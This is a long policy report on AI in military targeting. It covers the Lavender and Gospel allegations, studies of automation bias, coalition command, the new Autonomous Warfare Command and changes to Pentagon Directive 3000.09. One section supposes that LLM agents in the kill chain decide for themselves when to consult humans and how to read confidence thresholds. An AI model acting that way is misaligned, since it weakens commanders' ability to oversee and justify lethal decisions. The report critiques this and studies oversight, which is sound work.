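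At a hearing in Washington on 16 September, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. This appears to be the hearing listed in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, from Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university. None represented the Pentagon or the investigators, so they could raise the concern about speed but could not establish what the software did at Minab.

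The missing 2019 note also complicates the case against networked targeting, because a system that had linked it to the target file and shown it to the person approving the strike might have saved the school.

### Gospel and Lavender

The most detailed allegations that human review was nominal concern Israel's war in Gaza. They come mainly from the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed unnamed Israeli intelligence officers for the magazine +972. In articles from November 2023 and April 2024, he described Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender, which rates people by how likely they are to be militants.

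Six officers told Abraham that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. About two weeks in, staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found the system was right about 90% of the time. After that, the officers said, the army let them treat Lavender's list almost as an order. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mostly to make sure the person was a man.

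That check could flag a woman, who was probably on the list in error, but not a male civilian whose phone records resembled a militant's, however long the officer spent on it. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were there wrongly, although the army did not attack everyone listed.

One of Abraham's sources for the Gospel article compared the work to a factory and said commanders judged staff by how many targets they produced. Just Security cites the reporting on Lavender as an example of operators treating a program's recommendations as though a person had made the decision.

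The Israeli military disputes this account. In a reply to the Guardian in April 2024, it said it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the legal definition. Both accounts could be accurate, since the officers describe what people did rather than what the rules required. Logs of how long each file stayed open and how often analysts removed a name would do much to settle the dispute, but Israel has not published any.

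Lawyers judge decisions to attack by what a reasonable commander would have done. The Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal gave a standard version of this test in its 2003 judgment on General Stanislav Galić, asking whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, "making reasonable use of the information available", could have expected excessive civilian casualties. The test allows for the conditions of war and does not use hindsight. A commander who makes an honest mistake on good information has not broken the law.

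Targeting software makes it harder to decide what "available" means. The 2019 note on Minab was available in that the US government had it, but it was not on anyone's screen. A commander might reasonably rely on a system that has worked well. But the commander would struggle to call a 20-second check reasonable after learning that one name in ten is wrong, if there was time to look at a second source. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that an army cannot deliberately shorten the time for checking targets and then use the lack of time as an excuse. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) applies similar reasoning to Minab, treating the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions.

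### What experiments found about deference to software

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence or one's own judgment should have led to a different answer. Anonymous officers can describe this bias, but only an experiment can show how people would have decided without the machine.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who presented the 2023 directive, is the largest study in a military setting. Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft. Participants answered alone, then could change their answer after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew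 the most. Task difficulty also mattered, as did whether the experimenters had described the adviser as highly competent. An army that tells its officers how good a new system is may therefore make them worse at checking it.

Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, made the stakes more vivid by first showing participants pictures of what a drone strike does to civilians. The roughly 560 participants, over two experiments, then watched a rapid series of images marked as friend or enemy, saw one again without its mark, and had to decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, which is chance level.

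Neither study tested trained staff doing their own job. Medicine offers better evidence on professionals. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade 50 breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists gave the correct grade 80% of the time and the most experienced 82%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 20% and 46%. Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced got more than half of the misleading cases wrong.

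Training in AI did not remove the problem either. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on AI diagnosed written cases with advice from a language model, which they were free to ignore. Half received sound advice throughout and scored 85%. The other half, whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases, scored 73%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

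Unlike these volunteers, a targeting officer may have a lawyer and an analyst nearby, and may have seen the system fail before. But officers work long shifts, under commanders who want results, in a job where they may never learn that they were wrong. The experiments show that intelligent, well-meaning people defer to bad advice often enough to matter, but they cannot show how often this happens in a US or Israeli headquarters.

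### When software decides what to look for

An AI agent built on a large language model can choose its own steps, whereas the systems described so far mostly fill in steps that people have laid out. The agent receives a goal in plain language, makes a plan, uses tools such as databases or sensors, checks the results and tries again until it judges the task complete.

In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) imagines a commander who says there may be a hostage on one of several trucks and asks which one. An AI agent could search all the camera feeds, find that three show a patch of blue like the hostage's clothing, and name a truck with a probability. Older software could do this only if someone had already programmed it to look for hostages.

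Davidovic argues that the features that make agents useful here also take decisions away from people. An agent with initiative decides when it has enough evidence and when to consult a person. Even if it is told to ask when confidence is low, the language model interprets what "low" means in that case. The agent also breaks the commander's goal into smaller goals and reorders them as the situation changes. Its memory can lead it to treat two scenes differently even when they look identical to the operator. For example, if it once misread a vehicle's colour in the shade of trees, it may accept a weaker match the next time.

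From this she derives a minimum test, which is that human judgment must be among the main things one would mention to explain and justify why a force hit one target and not another. Since combining the data often determines which target is hit, she concludes that forces cannot justifiably use such agents to combine it in lethal operations under current or foreseeable conditions. She nevertheless considers a ban unrealistic.

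Her argument is more about future systems than current ones. She found no public evidence that Lattice, Anduril's battle-management platform, which she uses as an example, has a language-model agent at its core. But the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and days later the Pentagon's innovation unit announced a $100 million prize for software that lets people direct groups of autonomous vehicles in plain language.

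One objection to Davidovic's argument is that people exercise judgment earlier, when they build and test the agent. She accepts that people need not have control at every step, but says a developer's intentions are too remote to explain a strike that the agent's changing plans and memory helped to produce. Another objection is that people could supervise the agent as it works. She replies that the agent makes too many choices for a person to follow, so the supervisor would need a second AI system, which would also have to interpret things.

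Another objection is that a person still looks at the evidence and makes the final decision. The strength of this objection depends on what evidence the person can open. In the hostage case, an officer who can play the three video clips may see at once that the blue patch is a tarpaulin, but an officer who receives only "truck 4, 87%" has no evidence to judge. Her conclusion therefore seems too broad for agents that keep their evidence in a form people can check, at least when there are few targets and some time to check them.

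Human staff also interpret orders and decide what to bring to the commander. A general who asks an intelligence officer to find a truck hands over the same initiative as one who asks an AI agent. Unlike the agent, though, the officer can be tried for recklessness. The general can question either one, but an agent's explanation of its own choice may not match what produced it.

People under fire also misidentify targets without software. In August 2009, Ray Ramos was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) writes that software combining the sensor feeds and flagging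 contradictions might have changed the outcome.

Ramos still opposes letting a machine make the decision in close ground combat, where a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding or planting a bomb. He is more open to autonomous weapons at high altitude or on the open ocean. His mistake shows that human judgment alone doesn't reliably prevent errors, but one firefight can't show whether software would do better. Finding out would require comparing the error rates of people alone, software alone and both together in the same conditions.

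### What an approver needs

Time is the easiest of an approver's needs to quantify, because a headquarters can calculate how many reviewers it needs from the rate at which targets arrive. But extra time helps little if the officer spends it rereading the program's own summary.

Reviewers need independent information to make good use of those minutes. In an invented example, software proposes 100 targets, 20 of which are wrong because of outdated records. A reviewer with a fresh satellite image might spot 18 of the 20 errors, while a reviewer who spends the same time checking against the same outdated records might spot one. A bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026 would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). That might not have been enough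 at Minab, because the outdated record was itself a source that did not need AI. The second source has to be independent of the first one's mistakes, whether a person or a machine made them.

An army can test whether its reviewers are exercising judgment by inserting proposals it knows to be wrong, with safeguards to prevent anyone from carrying them out. Airport security managers do something similar when they insert pictures of fake weapons into X-ray scans. An approval rate of 99% is ambiguous because the software may be good, but a reviewer who approves 40 of 50 planted errors is exercising little judgment.

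The approver must also be able to refuse in practice. If a strike goes ahead when the review time runs out, the officer has only a veto, so an unanswered proposal should lapse. An officer whose commander counts targets will be penalized for each refusal and needs some protection. The officer also needs staff who can follow up on doubts by ordering a new image, calling another agency or working out a different plan. Schwartz reports in *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* that Central Command had one staff member assigned to reducing civilian casualties when the war with Iran began.

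## Who commands the machines when several services and allies share a network?

One country's drone may find a target, a second country's officer may approve the strike, and a third country's battery may fire. Each country keeps its own laws, limits on risk to civilians and political leaders. A shared network can send target data between them in seconds, but they transfer the authority to attack under separate agreements.

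### How countries lend each other their forces

NATO doctrine divides command into levels. A government keeps full command of its forces, including discipline, promotion and the right to bring them home. It lends a multinational commander only part of that authority. Operational control lets the commander give a unit missions, usually within limits of time, place or type of task. Tactical control only lets a commander direct the unit's movements in detail for a task it already has. A division with tactical control of an allied drone troop can send it to watch a particular road, but can't reassign it to guard an airfield.

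Services within one country use similar arrangements. An Army division can have tactical control of a US Air Force drone for an afternoon while the Air Force still maintains the drone and disciplines its crew.

These layers of command suit units of people better than networked machines. If staff in one country can use shared software to turn another country's drone camera without calling the drone's crew, they have taken some tactical control that nobody formally gave them.

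Multinational headquarters depend on common staff sections. Section 2 handles intelligence and section 3 handles operations, so a Norwegian officer in a Spanish-led headquarters knows which desk to go to. Countries also post liaison officers to each other's headquarters to explain what their forces can do and what their government will refuse.

Shared training gives people a reason to trust someone from another army. NATO has common minimum qualifications for soldiers who guide aircraft onto ground targets, so a pilot does not need to check how a foreign controller was trained. A similar qualification for AI targeting software would have to show that the user knows the conditions in which the software fails, such as fog.

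In *Command and Control in the Future* (2024), a RAND Europe study for the British defence ministry, Lucas, Harrison and colleagues expect forces to work often with partners they "can neither command nor control". They recommend running several command systems in parallel, sharing information selectively and holding demanding joint exercises.

### A strike that crosses three countries

Suppose a Dutch drone finds a rocket launcher beside a farm, American software ranks it as the most urgent target, and a Polish battery is best placed to hit it. All three operate under a multinational division. The countries and their rules are only an illustration.

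| Step | Who holds authority? | Who can stop it? | What could an automatic hand-over lose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drone finds the launcher | The Dutch crew, on a task from the division | The Dutch, by withholding the report | The crew's doubts about who is at the farm |
| The software ranks it | The American staff who set up the ranking | The same staff, by correcting the entry | A Dutch restriction that the program has no field for |
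| The division orders an attack | The division commander, within limits the governments agreed | The commander, on a lawyer's advice | The one point where somebody considers the whole case |
| The order reaches the battery | The division has tactical control; Poland keeps full command | A Polish officer with a veto | Poland's time to refuse |
| The battery fires | The Polish battery commander | The battery commander, if the order is plainly unlawful | A last check for new information |
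| The drone looks again | The Dutch crew films; the division judges the result | Nobody can undo the strike | A clear answer to who investigates a mistake |

A national caveat is a restriction that a government places on its forces in a coalition. For example, the Dutch government might allow its video to support attacks only if a Dutch officer has seen the estimate of civilian casualties. The Polish officer with the veto is called a red card holder. According to Utrecht University, red card teams ask whether they are allowed to strike a target, whether they want to, and whether they can with the means available. The second question matters because a government may not want to be associated with a strike even if it is lawful.

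Automation is tempting because these checks take time. Suppose the drone crew needs one minute to report, the software half a minute, the division two minutes, the Polish veto holder three, and the battery one and a half. The chain takes eight minutes, so the launcher escapes if it leaves after seven.

Instead of removing the veto, the division could send the file to the Polish officer and its own commander at the same time. The two reviews would then overlap, and the chain would take six minutes. A liaison officer who has already explained the Polish rules may save more time by keeping proposals that the Polish officer would veto off the list.

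Engineers can also write caveats into the software. A rule such as "no Dutch data for strikes within 200 metres of a house" is easy to attach to a report, and a computer will apply it reliably at any hour. But the rule covers only the cases its writers foresaw. If the Dutch crew saw children's bicycles outside a barn that the map lists as a storage building, the report must be able to include that observation, and someone has to read it.

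*Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), a paper for the British think tank RUSI, describes how full automation could lead to a drone investigating something a satellite has detected and sending its coordinates straight to an artillery unit, with no person in the kill chain. Britain's Digital Targeting Web, a programme to link the country's sensors and weapons, aims to match them automatically in this way.

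Keeping national systems apart is dangerous too. Tollast and colleagues warn that allies could use scarce missiles to attack the same target twice. One country's system could also present a site as a legitimate target when another country has marked it as a risk to civilians. In the farm example, a good connection could carry the Dutch warning to the Polish battery as quickly as the coordinates. NATO Allied Command Transformation, the headquarters that plans the alliance's modernisation, is developing a framework to link national targeting systems through modular AI. Whether it protects anyone at the farm depends partly on which warnings members agree to share through it.

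### The standards that allies bring

Each ally has a phrase for the part a person must play.

| Who | Wording |
|---|---|
| United States | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force |
| United Kingdom | "Context-appropriate human involvement", as a way to achieve meaningful human control |
| NATO | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility |
| Australia | Lawfulness, values-based principles and proportionate controls |
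| The group of 42 states | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" |

The British wording is part of the policy framework around JSP 936, the defence ministry's rules for dependable AI, which also call for appropriate human oversight. NATO adopted its principles of responsible use in 2021 and revised them in 2024. Australia published its defence AI policy in March 2026. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares these texts and criticises Australia for having principles but no published standard for officers who must act on a partner's AI recommendation.

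In CCW (2025), a working paper under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the group of 42 states notes "growing convergence" around context-appropriate human judgement and control. This wording differs from meaningful human control, which people, including The Cove, often say the group backs. The states' main point is that a draft text banning some autonomous weapons and restricting others is ready for negotiation.

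The group first took this position in a joint statement on 5 September 2025. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* counts 14 NATO members among the signatories, including France and Germany, although the list below the article contains 16. The United States, Britain and Australia did not sign. A coalition could therefore include a French drone and a British battery even though the two governments disagree about whether to start negotiating a treaty.

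That disagreement may matter less to the strike on the launcher than the wording suggests. None of the phrases in the table specifies how many seconds a veto holder should take or which evidence to open. The Cove calls the American, British and NATO versions "siblings", since all rest on the same basic law of war. The United States has not joined the 1977 protocol that contains much of this law, but it accepts many of the protocol's rules as custom. An American and a British lawyer could each defend a careful two-minute review under their own country's phrase but might struggle to defend a careless one.

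Definitions and caveats cause more practical trouble. In *AJP-3.9*, NATO's targeting doctrine, the United States reserves the right to follow its own doctrine in coalition operations because it defines "target" more narrowly. NATO's definition includes people or places that a force might want only to influence, not fire at. If a shared database has one column headed "target", an American and an ally could read the same entry differently. France has also entered reservations to NATO's air doctrine, while Britain adopts NATO doctrine where it can.

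### Does the strictest or the loosest partner win?

Who commands the machines depends on how the network uses its members. In the farm example, the strike needs Dutch data, American software and a Polish battery, so any of the three countries can block it, and the one with the strictest limits on a given target decides whether the strike can go ahead.

A kill web can let a strike go ahead as long as one country is willing. If a Polish officer refuses, the software may offer the target to a second country's battery, then a third's.

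Suppose, for illustration, that three countries each approve 80% of proposed strikes and decide independently. If all three must agree, about 51% of strikes go ahead (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If any one country's battery can carry out the strike, about 99% go ahead, because a strike is blocked only when all three refuse. Real allies share intelligence and legal training, so their refusals would overlap more and the gap would be smaller.

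There is little evidence from real coalitions. Euronews (2025) reported that Matthew Whitaker, the US ambassador to NATO, complained that national caveats on fighter jets make it harder for the alliance's top commander to respond immediately. The Dutch defence minister supported one harmonised set of rules. These statements suggest that partners with strict rules slow the others down. They also show political pressure to remove the restrictions. A harmonised rule could fall anywhere between the strictest and loosest national rules.

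An article in The Cove gives evidence of a different tendency. Written from an insider's perspective, it says Australians in a coalition work in practice to whatever standard the partner has built into the targeting tool. In its main scenario, an Australian commander receives a recommendation at 2:47 a.m. from a partner's model, with a confidence of 0.94. Partner analysts whom the commander has never met have watched the target for 16 hours. The commander has 90 seconds, including 30 for the legal officer, and asks whether they are operating to the partner's standard or their own.

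On this account, the rules of the country that owns the software prevail, whether they are strict or loose. The evidence is one officer's testimony, without figures or a named operation, but the mechanism is plausible. If an American screen shows an estimate of civilian deaths and a timer, an Australian will find it hard to apply a rule that depends on information the screen doesn't show.

The article proposes ways to resist this. The operator would read out the model's name, its confidence and the source of its data, and the commander would acknowledge each one. A second officer would have to agree to riskier strikes. The lawyer would ask whether Australian rules allow the strike regardless of the partner's standard. These steps would help only if they fit into the 90 seconds, and an exercise could test whether they do.

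A coalition could settle much of the argument over national vetoes by counting how often one country refused to attack a target and another then attacked it. A high count would show that vetoes protect governments from blame without protecting the people near the target.

### Do networks centralise decisions or free subordinates?

Within each country, officers disagree about whether the same networks will finish off mission command or rescue it.

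*Mission (Command) Complete* (McGiffin, 2024) argues that networks with AI are removing the original reason for mission command, which was that generals could not direct a distant battle in detail. A senior commander with current information and fast analysis can decide without delegating more authority, and intermediate headquarters become "extraneous and cumbersome". Control may move back up the chain of command as autonomous machines replace some subordinate units.

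He expects mid-level headquarters to lose the most freedom, including the colonel who might have told the general that an order was a bad idea. He does not expect everyone below the top to lose it, since front-line units spread over long distances may need more freedom than mission command now gives them.

In *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, Matei and Reed (2025) see the same tools as support for subordinates. They cite research showing that extra information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse. They conclude that units should send large amounts of data up the chain and get back only what they need. In their imagined example, a Ukrainian captain near Bakhmut sees a suspected armoured column on a screen, with a suggestion that it may be an artillery staging point, and requests a strike without studying the full video feeds.

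The captain acts quickly, but only on the information the filter let through. Matei and Reed acknowledge that commanders may use the new visibility to micromanage and that people may trust the software too much. They propose careful integration, which is more an aim than a method. Neither essay tests its prediction in a real headquarters.

The number of strikes limits how much a general can decide personally. At the rate of the 2026 campaign against Iran, about 340 strikes a day, a general who spent three minutes on each would need 17 hours. Tollast and colleagues conclude that in a large war mid-level and even junior commanders will have to authorise most strikes. They doubt British politicians are ready for this. During the campaigns against terrorism, ministers and officials got used to following sensitive operations closely. One defence official also said pictures of the damage now reach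 social media instantly, so ministers have to answer for it.

Delegation also has a military drawback. Brigades with longer-range weapons can use them on immediate threats, such as enemy drone crews, and leave open the railway that supplies those crews. Tollast and colleagues fear that this will produce a force that wears the enemy down without defeating it. They see some signs of this in Ukraine, where the hunt for drone crews can divert reconnaissance from more important targets.

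Jamming also shifts decisions to lower ranks, because generals can't direct units they can't reach. A force may therefore centralise command in the first week of fighting, while its links work, and depend on junior officers in the second. Those officers will be poorly prepared if they have been trained for years to wait for instructions on a screen.

Software makes a third arrangement possible, in which senior staff set the filters, priorities and thresholds for the whole force and captains approve individual strikes. Every captain then appears to have more authority than before, but works from a list that headquarters has shaped. An audit of who approved each strike would not show headquarters' influence unless it also recorded who last changed the settings.

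### Smaller headquarters and more machines per person

AI staff tools allow a headquarters to run with fewer people. *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, a paper from NATO's air power centre, JAPCC, proposes raising targeting capacity more than tenfold without adding human targeteers. If 20 people working 12-hour shifts now handle 100 targets a day, each target gets 144 minutes of staff time. If the same staff handled ten times as many targets, each would get about 14 minutes. Whether 14 minutes is enough depends on which work the software takes over.

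A smaller staff also has fewer people free to follow up an officer's doubts. Planners for the Digital Targeting Web listed "automation by default, human by exception" as a principle on their slides in March 2026, along with the principle that legal and ethical checks must speed operations up. Tollast and colleagues reply that safeguards inherently slow a process. They are mostly right, although an early check against the no-strike list can save staff the hour they would have spent planning a forbidden attack.

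The same pressure applies to operators. Researchers on robot control estimate how many machines one person can handle with a simple formula:

machines per operator = 1 + (time a machine can run unattended ÷ time it needs from the operator)

If a drone can fly alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, the formula gives a ratio of ten drones to one operator. It assumes the drones take turns. If five of them find a possible target in the same minute, the last waits four minutes for the operator's attention.

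Experiments suggest the number of machines one person can supervise depends heavily on the task. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) asked 42 US Navy personnel to redirect simulated missiles in flight towards urgent new targets. Each person supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles. With 16, their performance and their grasp of the situation got significantly worse. The missiles flew themselves, so the hard part was deciding where to send them.

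One person can direct far more machines by commanding them in groups. In exercises for the US research agency DARPA that ended in 2021, one commander directed a swarm of more than 100 small ground and air robots by assigning tactics to groups of them. But sending 30 robots to surround a building is a different job from judging 30 possible targets. Actual drone warfare still uses many more people per machine, and the crews that CSIS studied in Ukraine had three to six people for a single strike.

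A required ratio of drones to operators also limits how long an operator can spend judging each target. If one operator must supervise 20 armed drones and each finds a possible target every ten minutes, two decisions arrive every minute and each gets 30 seconds at most. Buyers who want two minutes per decision must limit each operator to five such drones or let the software decide some cases.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

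The United States is now planning a headquarters to bring its scattered drone efforts together, an idea that started smaller. In April 2026, US Southern Command, which covers Latin America, set up its own regional version, according to its *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). DefenseScoop reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also promised Congress a "sub-unified" command that month, which would sit under an existing combatant command. The Pentagon was asking for about $74 billion for drones and counter-drone systems in fiscal 2027, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon’s New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026).

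On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would have a four-star commander and become the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). It would also have "service-like authorities" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Combatant commands normally fight with forces that the services recruit, train and equip. Special Operations Command is the main precedent for a combatant command that also buys some of its own equipment. Hegseth said he wanted to "fuse procurement with operations" so that operators and engineers can adapt machines together.

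Each service will set up a component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). The Army moved first when its acting secretary ordered a new command for autonomous systems on 1 October and put one office in charge of buying the most important of these systems (*US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*, Military Times, 2026). To create the command, the Army is converting an existing headquarters, Futures and Concepts Command, according to *Army converts Futures and Concepts Command to Futures and Autonomy Command* (Myers, 2026).

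A temporary team called Project Agincourt is preparing the joint command. Its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, set deadlines in a memo of 30 November, which Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained:

- by 4 December 2026, send guidance to the joint force and direct the services on career fields for robotics
- by 31 December, confer with Congress on the powers to buy equipment and act like a service
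- by 7 January 2027, nominate the first commander
- by 1 October 2027, reach initial operational capability

A new combatant command needs legislation. West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress does not pass it, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The Pentagon could therefore build much of the organisation before Congress settles the command's powers.

The new command could improve control because a single headquarters could set one qualification for drone operators, collect accident reports from every service and stop buying a system that crews can't supervise. Career fields shared across the services would also keep experienced people in the job. But putting buyers and users in the same command removes some of the separation between the people who want a weapon quickly and the people who decide whether it is ready. The approved mission, as described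 in the memo, is to build cheap unmanned capabilities rapidly and win the "cost exchange", with no mention of human judgment.

The announcements also leave open who would command the drones in a war. If the new headquarters sends a swarm to the Middle East, Central Command could take operational control, as it does with other forces. Or the new headquarters could keep control of the software and update it from the United States while Central Command chooses the targets. In that case, a change to the recognition software could alter what the swarm attacks without a new order from the commander responsible for the strikes.

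## What do current rules require of links, operators and approval?

If a software update substantially changes which targets an American drone swarm attacks, three senior Pentagon officials must approve the swarm again before it goes back into service. The rule dates from 2023 and comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. When the first version appeared in November 2012, no other country had published such a detailed policy, according to Human Rights Watch. Both versions bind the Pentagon but not the CIA, which has also used armed drones. Neither is a law, so the Pentagon can change the text without a vote in Congress.

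### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The two Department of Defense texts share a structure and the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", and they differ mostly in the details.

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Lost link | A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not attack targets that no operator has selected | No such sentence |
| Limits on each attack | Time | Time, area and other conditions |
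| If the weapon cannot keep to the limits | End the attack or ask the operator | The same |
| What testing must do | "Ensure" that the weapon works as anticipated | "Provide sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Changes to an approved weapon | New tests | New tests, and a new senior review if the change is substantial |
| Defensive weapons that need no senior review | Those at the crewed base or on the crewed vehicle they defend | Also remote weapons on a network, and weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles |
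| Who can ask for a waiver | Three officials together | Any one of four officials |
| "Specific target group" | No definition | A particular formation, not a type of target |

Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, reviewed the new text for the think tank CNAS in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. He calls "sufficient confidence" a softer requirement than "ensure", but welcomes several additions, including a duty to account for risks to people and things that are not targets. He reads the new limit on area as barring the Pentagon from fielding a weapon that is unbounded in time and geography. However, the directive sets no maximum for either, so the limit could be an hour in a five-kilometre square or a month in the South China Sea.

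### The missing sentence about lost links

The 2012 sentence required engineers to design semi-autonomous weapons on drones and other uncrewed platforms so that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", they would attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. A drone that lost its link could finish its attack on a rocket launcher that its operator had locked on to, but it could not choose another launcher to attack.

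The Pentagon's published reasons for issuing a new edition don't cover this deletion. In the official article *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, Garamone cites advances in technology and changes in the department's structure and the security environment, and describes the core of the directive as unchanged. On 30 January 2023 a Pentagon official explained several other edits to civil society groups, saying, for example, that the drafters had removed the word "control" from one passage because people kept asking how it differed from "judgment". Human Rights Watch took notes at the briefing, and its published account mentions no explanation for deleting the lost-link sentence. Scharre doesn't discuss the deletion either, but he had promised to comment only on the most significant changes and may have thought it minor.

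On paper, removing the 2012 sentence is a fairly minor change. A semi-autonomous weapon is by definition one meant to attack only what an operator has selected. A drone that starts choosing and attacking its own targets when its link fails therefore has an autonomous mode, and the 2023 text requires senior review for any weapon with such a mode, unless a defensive exemption applies. Under the 2012 version, senior officials could also approve a weapon that fell outside the sentence, so the drone would face much the same review under either version. The drafters may simply have thought the sentence redundant.

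The deletion could matter more in testing. Testers could check compliance with the old sentence by cutting the link and seeing whether the drone attacked anything new. The Department of Defense's 2023 text requires weapons to work as anticipated against realistic countermeasures, and its glossary lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. A competent tester will still cut the link, but the directive no longer specifies what the drone must do next.

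The new wording also depends on whether a weapon has any mode in which its users intend it to act autonomously. If a drone loses its link and its tracker slips from a tank to the tractor beside it, nobody intended that, so the drone has no autonomous mode and needs no senior review. A tester could have argued that the design broke an explicit rule in the 2012 text. The 2023 text treats the slip as a failure and requires the services to reduce the risk of such failures to "acceptable levels".

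The rule about ending an attack does not replace the missing sentence, because losing contact does not trigger it. Suppose officials have approved a drone as an autonomous weapon, and a commander gives it one hour to hunt for launchers in a five-kilometre square. If its link fails after two minutes, the drone can search for another 58 minutes and still comply. It must stop or ask for input only if it can't complete the attack within the hour, the square and any other limits, and with no link it can only stop.

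### Senior review and the waiver

An autonomous weapon that falls outside the exemptions needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first approval, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

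At the first review, the officials examine the design. They verify that commanders and operators will be able to exercise appropriate judgment, that the weapon can operate within its limits of time and area, and that a preliminary legal review has taken place. By the second review, tests must have demonstrated that the controls and training allow people to exercise that judgment, and that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it doesn't work as intended. The officials decide how much proof is enough.

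Outsiders know little about how the review works in practice. At the 2023 briefing, the official would not comment on individual weapons. In March 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review, according to DefenseScoop (2023). The review may have discouraged the services from proposing autonomous weapons, the weapons they wanted may have been exempt, or some may have escaped notice. Scharre points out that the old buying process didn't require officials to ask whether a weapon needed review, and that it wasn't clear whom to ask. The 2023 text set up a working group to answer such questions. It also requires the Pentagon's buyers to document why an exempt weapon is exempt, both before development and again before fielding.

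In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, which removes the check by officials outside the service that wants the weapon. The 2012 text had the three reviewing officials request the waiver and excluded the legal review from it. Now any one of four officials can make the request, and the waiver clause no longer excludes the legal review. That change has limited effect because another clause still requires the services to review the legality of every such weapon they buy or modify. Testing and operator training also remain mandatory.

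### Defence over a network

The exemptions cover weapons that have to react quickly. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon needs no senior review if it defends a staffed base or a crewed vehicle against urgent or mass attacks and fires only at "materiel" (equipment). This rules out targeting a soldier on foot, but an aircraft counts as materiel even with a pilot inside, so the exemption would cover a battery like the one that shot down the British Tornado in 2003.

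Until 2023, the weapon had to be at the base or on the vehicle it defended to be exempt from senior review. Scharre explains that this gave people physical control, because they could walk over and shut the weapon down if it malfunctioned. The 2023 text adds "networked defense", in which the weapon can be somewhere else. Officers defending an airbase can now supervise a launcher 40 kilometres away without senior review, but they depend on a data link to stop it.

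The text is unclear about what should happen if that link fails. By definition, operators of such a weapon must be able to end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, even when the system fails. Since the glossary counts jamming as a cause of failure, a strict reader could conclude that the launcher must stop firing once its supervisor can't reach it. A looser reader could say that designers meet the requirement by providing a link that normally works. Officers expecting a missile attack have good reason to prefer the second reading, because under the first an enemy could stop the launcher from firing by jamming the link.

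Another new exemption covers weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Scharre notes that the Pentagon could now put a system like Aegis on an uncrewed ship without special approval. Oddly, this exemption doesn't require the attack to be urgent or massive, while the one for weapons that protect crews does.

Here is how the 2023 text would treat six cases.

| System | Does the directive apply? | Senior review? |
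|---|---|---|
| An attack drone that a pilot steers by hand, through a cable, all the way to the target | No | No |
| A drone that loses its link and finishes an attack on a launcher its operator selected | Yes, as a semi-autonomous weapon | No |
| A drone that loses its link and searches for a new launcher | Yes, as an autonomous weapon | Yes, twice |
| A launcher 40 km from the base it defends, with a remote supervisor | Yes, as an operator-supervised weapon | No, if it fires only at equipment in urgent or mass attacks |
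| A gun that defends an uncrewed boat, with a remote supervisor | Yes, as an operator-supervised weapon | No, if it fires only at equipment |
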